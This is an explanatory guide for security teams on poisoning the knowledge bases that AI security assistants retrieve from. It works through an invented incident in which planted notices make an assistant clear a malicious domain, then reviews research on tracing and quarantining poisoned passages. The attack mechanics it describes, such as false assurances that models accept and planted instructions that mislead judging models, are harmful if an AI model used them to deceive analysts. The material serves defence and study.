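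The Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US grid, then corrected the story. A few days later, it reported that an employee checking Yahoo email had triggered the alert and that investigators did not believe the Russian government had targeted the utility. Traffic to the same address was also occurring elsewhere in the country.

Nobody lost power, but the case caused national alarm and took up the utility's and investigators' time. An attacker could produce a similar result by getting a harmless address onto a list, although this case involved neither an AI assistant nor poisoned intelligence.

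Isolating and examining the laptop was a reasonable response to a single match, because it took little effort and was easy to reverse. The public claim of an attack on the grid needed much more evidence, including checks on whether the laptop could reach any control system and what else used the address. Those checks would have taken time, but delaying the announcement would have done little harm because the laptop was disconnected.

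### Reversible containment

A SOC can sometimes take a limited measure right away, then decide after a review whether to isolate the system fully. For example, it could block one server's traffic to a suspicious domain for two hours while the server's other work continues.

Some products support a stronger version of this. daily.dev's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* describes a feature that blocks most of a compromised device's network traffic but keeps the device connected to security services. Analysts can still investigate it and, presumably, release it remotely.

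The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61* lists criteria from an older edition of NIST's guidance that help here: the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the availability of services, how completely the measure works and how long it will last. A temporary block does well on evidence and availability, but it may contain the attack only partly, because attackers often have more than one way to reach a machine. It may also warn them that someone has noticed.

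Even a measure that is easy to undo can cause permanent harm. Reconnecting a payment server takes minutes, but that doesn't help if the company has already missed a deadline. *IR-4 Incident Handling*, which reproduces a NIST security control, says organisations should consider whether automatically disabling a system conflicts with the need to keep operating.

The level of review should also depend on the scale of the action. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an attacker can provoke automated containment that disables access across an organisation. An administrator can reverse the locking of one account, but not if the system has also locked out the administrators.

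Reversible containment is therefore a good middle course for one machine or account, provided that the SOC sets limits:

- The system can act on only a few machines or accounts before a person has to approve more.
- Administrator accounts and critical servers are exempt from fully automatic isolation.
- Every temporary measure has a review time, when a person decides whether to extend, strengthen or remove it.
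- At least one emergency account can reverse the measure and is outside the automated system's control.

A measure should not expire automatically at its review time, because that would reconnect an infected machine if the analysts were too busy to check it. daily.dev reports that Microsoft advises customers to adjust its automatic disruption feature by device group instead of turning it off, which would let a SOC treat laptops and payment servers differently.

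### Can a second model be the reviewer?

Thurner and colleagues interviewed an engineer who described a system in which one AI agent points out another's mistakes. Such a reviewer would be available at night and could read every answer, but it may accept the same false evidence as the agent it reviews.

*Trusting the Tool* reports a large test of this problem using computer code. The researchers asked models to find vulnerabilities in 916 pairs of functions, each pair made up of a vulnerable version and a repaired one. They attached notes from an analysis program. Some of the notes were false, either listing a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

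False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. The models often responded to an alarm by looking for the supposedly missing check and finding it. After an assurance, they more often repeated the claim and moved on. One model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

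That is a worrying pattern for a SOC, since an attacker who wants an alert closed will plant an assurance. When the researchers asked the same model to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, close to the 79% it refuted among false alarms. Its main problem seems to have been that it didn't check the assurances in the first place.

Telling a model to be sceptical did not reliably help. One instruction raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points in the first set of functions, but by only 7 points in a second set, which was not statistically significant. Having the model commit to a verdict before it saw the notes, a form of cognitive forcing, also did little against false assurances.

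Checking the claims in a separate call worked better. The model first compared each claim with the code. In the next call, it was given the claims that the code contradicted and returned its verdict. On new functions, this raised one model's accuracy when it was given false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

The code contained everything needed to disprove the false notes. A SOC's reviewing model would need comparable evidence, such as network records, asset data and purchasing records. If it searches only the same knowledge base, it will find the same poisoned pages. It should be instructed to check individual claims ("Does any internal record show this vendor?") before giving an overall verdict.

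Even then, the second model should not count as one of the two people. A reasonable rule is to let it send cases to an analyst but not approve high-impact decisions. An attacker could still make it send cases unnecessarily to create extra work, so the SOC should track how many it sends.

### Deciding the invented incident

The finance server is critical, so closing its alert requires two people and outside evidence. The timeline adds invented details to the earlier account. The alert arrives near the end of the night shift, and the company must send supplier payments later that morning.

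| Minutes after the alert | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The analyst records "unsure, ask the owner about backup software" | The assistant's verdict is still hidden |
| 2 | The analyst reads the "benign" verdict and keeps the alert open | One person can't close an alert on this server |
| 4 | The analyst blocks the server's traffic to the domain and its IP address, with a review after two hours | A mistaken block would only interrupt backup check-ins |
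| 5 | The analyst calls a colleague, who receives the alert but not the assistant's answer | The colleague starts separately |
| 15 | The server's owner says that backups stay in the building and nobody installed this vendor's software | This evidence comes from outside the knowledge base |
| 20 | The colleague searches by IP address and finds the threat report's list of ranges | The search doesn't depend on the false notice |
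| 25 | Both analysts decide to isolate the server, and the owner moves the payments to a standby system | The evidence now justifies a costlier measure |

The SOC doesn't close the alert. Full isolation is still necessary after the block, because the attackers may have another way to control the server. The isolation should keep the connection to the security tools so the team can collect evidence.

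The first protective step took four minutes, and the full decision took 25. Both were within the average breakout time of 48 minutes, although a faster attacker could have spread before the analysts isolated the server. If the owner hadn't answered the phone, the analysts could have kept the block in place and tried the purchasing department or another manager. An attempted connection from the server to a different suspicious address would have been a reason to isolate it without waiting.

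Two decisions can wait. The team should not wipe the server until it has copied the evidence, and it should not publicly name the criminal group based on a two-year-old list of address ranges. Correcting the assistant is more pressing because the false notice and its two copies are still in the knowledge base, so the next analyst who asks about the domain could get the same answer.

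## Tracing a poisoned answer and correcting its effects

A SOC that finds a false document in its knowledge base will want to delete it at once. That stops the next wrong answer, but it can also destroy the evidence needed to find earlier wrong answers and the decisions that followed them. A safer order is:

1. Save the question, the retrieved passages, the versions of their documents and the answer.
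2. Find the passage responsible.
3. Quarantine it and its copies.
4. List every other answer that used them.
5. Reopen the decisions that followed.
6. Warn partners who received the same intelligence.

If tracing takes more than a few minutes, the SOC can quarantine every suspect passage after the first step and release the sound ones later.

Xu and colleagues classed four defences as mainly protecting the knowledge base, and two of these trace poisoned passages after an attack. Tracing research is mostly limited to finding the poisoned document, so a SOC has to plan for itself how to correct the decisions that document influenced.

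### Records that must already exist

A team can't reconstruct an answer if nobody recorded how the assistant produced it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a system that logs the ranked passages and their identifiers, the exact text given to the model, the full prompt and the answer. This logging needs no extra model calls. A SOC also needs a few more records to connect each answer to a decision.

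| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Question, time, analyst and ticket number | Connects the answer to an alert |
| Ranked passages with identifiers, including some that missed the cut | Shows what the search returned and what it left out |
| Exact text and full prompt given to the model | Lets the team repeat the run |
| Answer, citations and model version | Shows what the analyst read and which model wrote it |
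| Saved document versions, with origin and date of entry | Preserves a page that the attacker later edits or deletes |
| Action recorded in the ticket | Shows which answers affected a decision |

The SOC should keep these records outside the knowledge base, or the assistant may retrieve the poisoned text from its own log. It should also keep them for longer than the 30 days that would cover the invented incident, because a planted wiki page can go unnoticed for years.

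### Removing passages and asking again

Cui and Liu's system applies the removal test from the citation check to the saved prompt, hiding text and asking the model again.

In their example, someone asks for the capital of Australia. One passage correctly names Canberra, another says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a planted note gives Sydney as the capital. The model answers "Sydney". The system hides the passages containing "Sydney" one at a time and finds that the answer depends on the planted note. It then hides the note's sentences one at a time, and finally shortens the most influential one to the smallest phrase on which the wrong answer depends.

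Copies can support each other, so the system keeps the first text hidden while it looks for a second and then a third. It stops after three rounds by default, which might be just enough for the three copies in the invented incident.

The researchers tested the system with five attacks, six models and two question sets. They used a character-level F1 score to measure how closely the marked text matched the planted text. Average scores were 0.86–0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69–0.96 on MS-MARCO. Earlier methods that the researchers adapted to mark short stretches of text scored 0.31–0.82 on Natural Questions, though their original designers might have adapted them better.

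One of the six models, gpt-5-mini, declined to answer 88–97% of the poisoned questions, so its results are based on few errors. The system reruns only the model, using the saved passages, so it doesn't test what happens when the SOC removes a document and other passages take its place in the search results.

### Scoring each passage

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, which scores each passage on its own, so copies can't hide one another's influence.

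RAGOrigin first sets how many search results to examine. If the assistant normally reads five passages, RAGOrigin runs the question with passages 1–5, then with 6–10, and so on. It stops once half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. In the invented incident, the first group would produce the wrong answer, "benign". The second group starts with the criminals' address ranges and probably would not, so RAGOrigin would stop after ten passages. If the second group contained more copies and also produced "benign", RAGOrigin would continue to the next group.

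Each passage then receives three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and how well that model can predict the wrong answer from it. RAGOrigin converts each score to a z-score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations, and takes the mean:

responsibility = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / 3

Suppose the false notice has z-scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, and the genuine threat report has 0.3, 0.6 and −1.2. Their responsibility scores are 1.2 and −0.1. The report is relevant to the question, but it makes the wrong answer less likely. RAGOrigin then sorts the passages into two groups by score and flags the higher group.

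In the main tests, which covered nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean passages it examined and missed fewer than 1% of the poisoned ones. Removing the flagged passages reduced the attacks' success rate from 69–100% of questions to at most 1%. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs.

These results assume that poisoning caused the error. Sorting passages into two groups marks some as suspect even when the model simply made a mistake, so a SOC should first ask the model the question without giving it any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error may come from its training.

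Zhang and colleagues also tested RAGForensics, the method from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). After a user reports a wrong answer, RAGForensics uses a language model to judge which passages are poisoned. On Natural Questions, it missed at most 1% of the texts that planted false answers but 61–80% of those that made the assistant refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher miss rate to instructions in the planted texts that also misled the judging model. A SOC therefore shouldn't rely on a model's judgement alone to decide that a document is safe.

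The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) lists ContextCite among the methods that trace an answer to parts of the model's input. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, ContextCite missed 24–36% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged a similar share of clean ones.

### Tracing influential words

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a system that looks for the words that push the model towards an answer. TRACE runs before the assistant replies and does not require anyone to report an error first.

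TRACE measures how much each token (a word or part of a word) affects the model's likelihood of continuing with "Yes, the answer is:".

influence of token i = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, taken with respect to xᵢ

Here y is that fixed phrase, x is the text and xᵢ is the vector for token i. A high value means that a small change to the token's vector would greatly change the probability of the phrase. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase appears in enough passages, a second check measures which tokens most affect how likely the model is to produce that phrase. TRACE raises an alert if the same tokens recur in the second check.

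The researchers used the PoisonedRAG attack on three question sets and six small open models, with five poisoned documents and five retrieved passages per question. They report detection above 90% for nearly all the models and false alarms below 10%, but not at the same setting. With a balanced setting, tested on three of the models, they detected 88.13% of attacks and had false alarms on 13.16% of clean questions.

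A 13% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 questions retrieve poisoned passages, the balanced setting would raise about 9 correct alerts and 1,315 false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screening step rather than an automatic block.

TRACE raises more false alarms when several genuine passages agree. The rate rose to 39.22% on 17 clean questions for which at least three passages supported the correct answer. Widely copied genuine warnings could therefore set off TRACE, much as they could mislead TrustRAG's filter.

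TRACE was faster than RAGForensics in a comparison across three models and three question sets, taking about 1–9 seconds per question compared with 5–17. It also detected 95–100% of attacks, while RAGForensics detected 85–99%. However, TRACE ran at its most sensitive setting, and false-alarm rates were not included in the comparison.

Several of TRACE's limits matter for a SOC. CorruptRAG needs only one planted document, and the researchers haven't validated TRACE against attacks that use just one. In the invented incident, the false vendor's name appears in three passages, fewer than the four that the balanced setting requires. The tests used questions with open answers, and Chen and colleagues warn that results may differ for true-or-false questions, which are close to SOC questions such as "Is this domain malicious?" TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a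 self-hosted open model allows but a commercial service usually doesn't.

TRACE's list of influential phrases could still help an investigator. If the false vendor's name is on it, a search for that name may find copies that the assistant hasn't retrieved yet.

### Quarantining the notice and its copies

Twenty-five minutes after the alert in the invented incident, both analysts have decided to isolate the finance server. One saves the record of the assistant's run. Hiding all three copies at once confirms that the "benign" answer depended on them.

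At minute 45, the SOC quarantines the support page, the feed's copy and the community entry. Quarantine removes them from the search index, any stored answers and the assistant's memory, but keeps the originals as evidence. The team also blocks content that originates from the support page, because the feed's next update would otherwise bring the notice back.

The team also searches for the domain and the vendor's name in case someone has paraphrased the notice. If an attacker had instead changed one sentence in a useful wiki page, restoring the previous version would be better than quarantining the page.

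The analyst then repeats the whole search with the original question and several rewordings. The criminals' address ranges now reach the model, and the assistant calls the domain suspicious.

### Reopening the earlier decisions

The team looked up the passage's identifier in the retrieval log and found that the search had returned the notice for 14 earlier questions over 17 days. Only four of them mentioned vaultsync.example. The other ten were about backup software or traffic that repeats every minute, so the team would have missed them by searching the questions for the domain.

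A retrieved passage doesn't always affect the answer. The team removes the notice and its copies, then asks all 14 questions again, several times each because a model's answers can vary. Nine answers stay the same in substance and five change. Two of those five had helped analysts close alerts, so the SOC reopens those alerts. In a larger case, the SOC should reopen the closed alerts before rerunning the questions, since nobody is watching those alerts.

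| Reopened alert | Original reason for closing | New evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payroll laptop contacting vaultsync.example, closed 11 days earlier | The assistant called it backup software | Network records show connections every minute since then, and the laptop has no backup software | The SOC isolates the laptop |
| A test server contacting another domain every minute, closed 6 days earlier | The assistant cited the notice as proof that such traffic is normal | The owner and a purchase record confirm that it is the company's monitoring software | The SOC closes the alert again, with better evidence |

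The attackers may have reached the finance server through the laptop. A search of the network logs for the domain would also have found it, but not the test server. The second alert was harmless, but the SOC couldn't have known that from a false notice.

Two of the other three changed answers led to no action. An analyst had pasted the third into a shift-handover note, which the team corrects. The company adds closed tickets to the knowledge base once a month, so neither wrong verdict had entered it yet.

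The SOC then warns the feed's operator, the member who posted the community entry and two partner companies that had received the SOC's earlier assessment of the domain. The warning lists the domain, the support page, the known copies and the dates, and separates what the team has confirmed from what it suspects. The SOC also asks recipients to check their closed alerts as well as their knowledge bases. It sends the warning privately at first because the attackers may read the community platform, and posts there only after isolating both machines.

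The SOC isolates the laptop two hours after the finance server's alert and finishes the warnings four hours later. But containment takes 11 days when measured from the laptop's own alert, which was wrongly closed.

### Rehearsing with harmless documents

A SOC can test these steps by planting a harmless false document. The document might describe an invented product and a domain reserved for testing. A simulated alert would give analysts a reason to ask the assistant about it. The organisers record every copy and set a removal date. During the test, they disconnect the assistant from automated actions and keep the document out of shared feeds, where another organisation might believe it.

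Some rehearsals should use one document and others several copies, because the tracing methods handle the two cases differently. The rehearsals should also mix false reassurances with false warnings and include some true documents about new products, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

The table gives invented results from 40 questions spread over three months, with five retrieved passages per question.

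| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of retrieved passages | 30 planted passages / 200 retrieved | 15% |
| Share of wrong answers | 12 wrong answers / 40 questions | 30% |
| Share that analysts catch | 7 caught / 12 wrong answers | 58% |
| Time to correction | Median time from a wrong answer to the correction of its last effect | 3 days |

A new filter should lower the first two measures, and a better display of sources should raise the third. The SOC should also count correct answers, so that it doesn't mistake refusals for success.

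With only 12 wrong answers, the 95% interval around the 58% runs from about 32% to 81%, so one rehearsal can't show whether analysts have improved since the last. SOCs should measure time to correction from when the wrong answer was given rather than from its discovery. Otherwise, a SOC that takes months to notice an error could still report a correction time of two hours.
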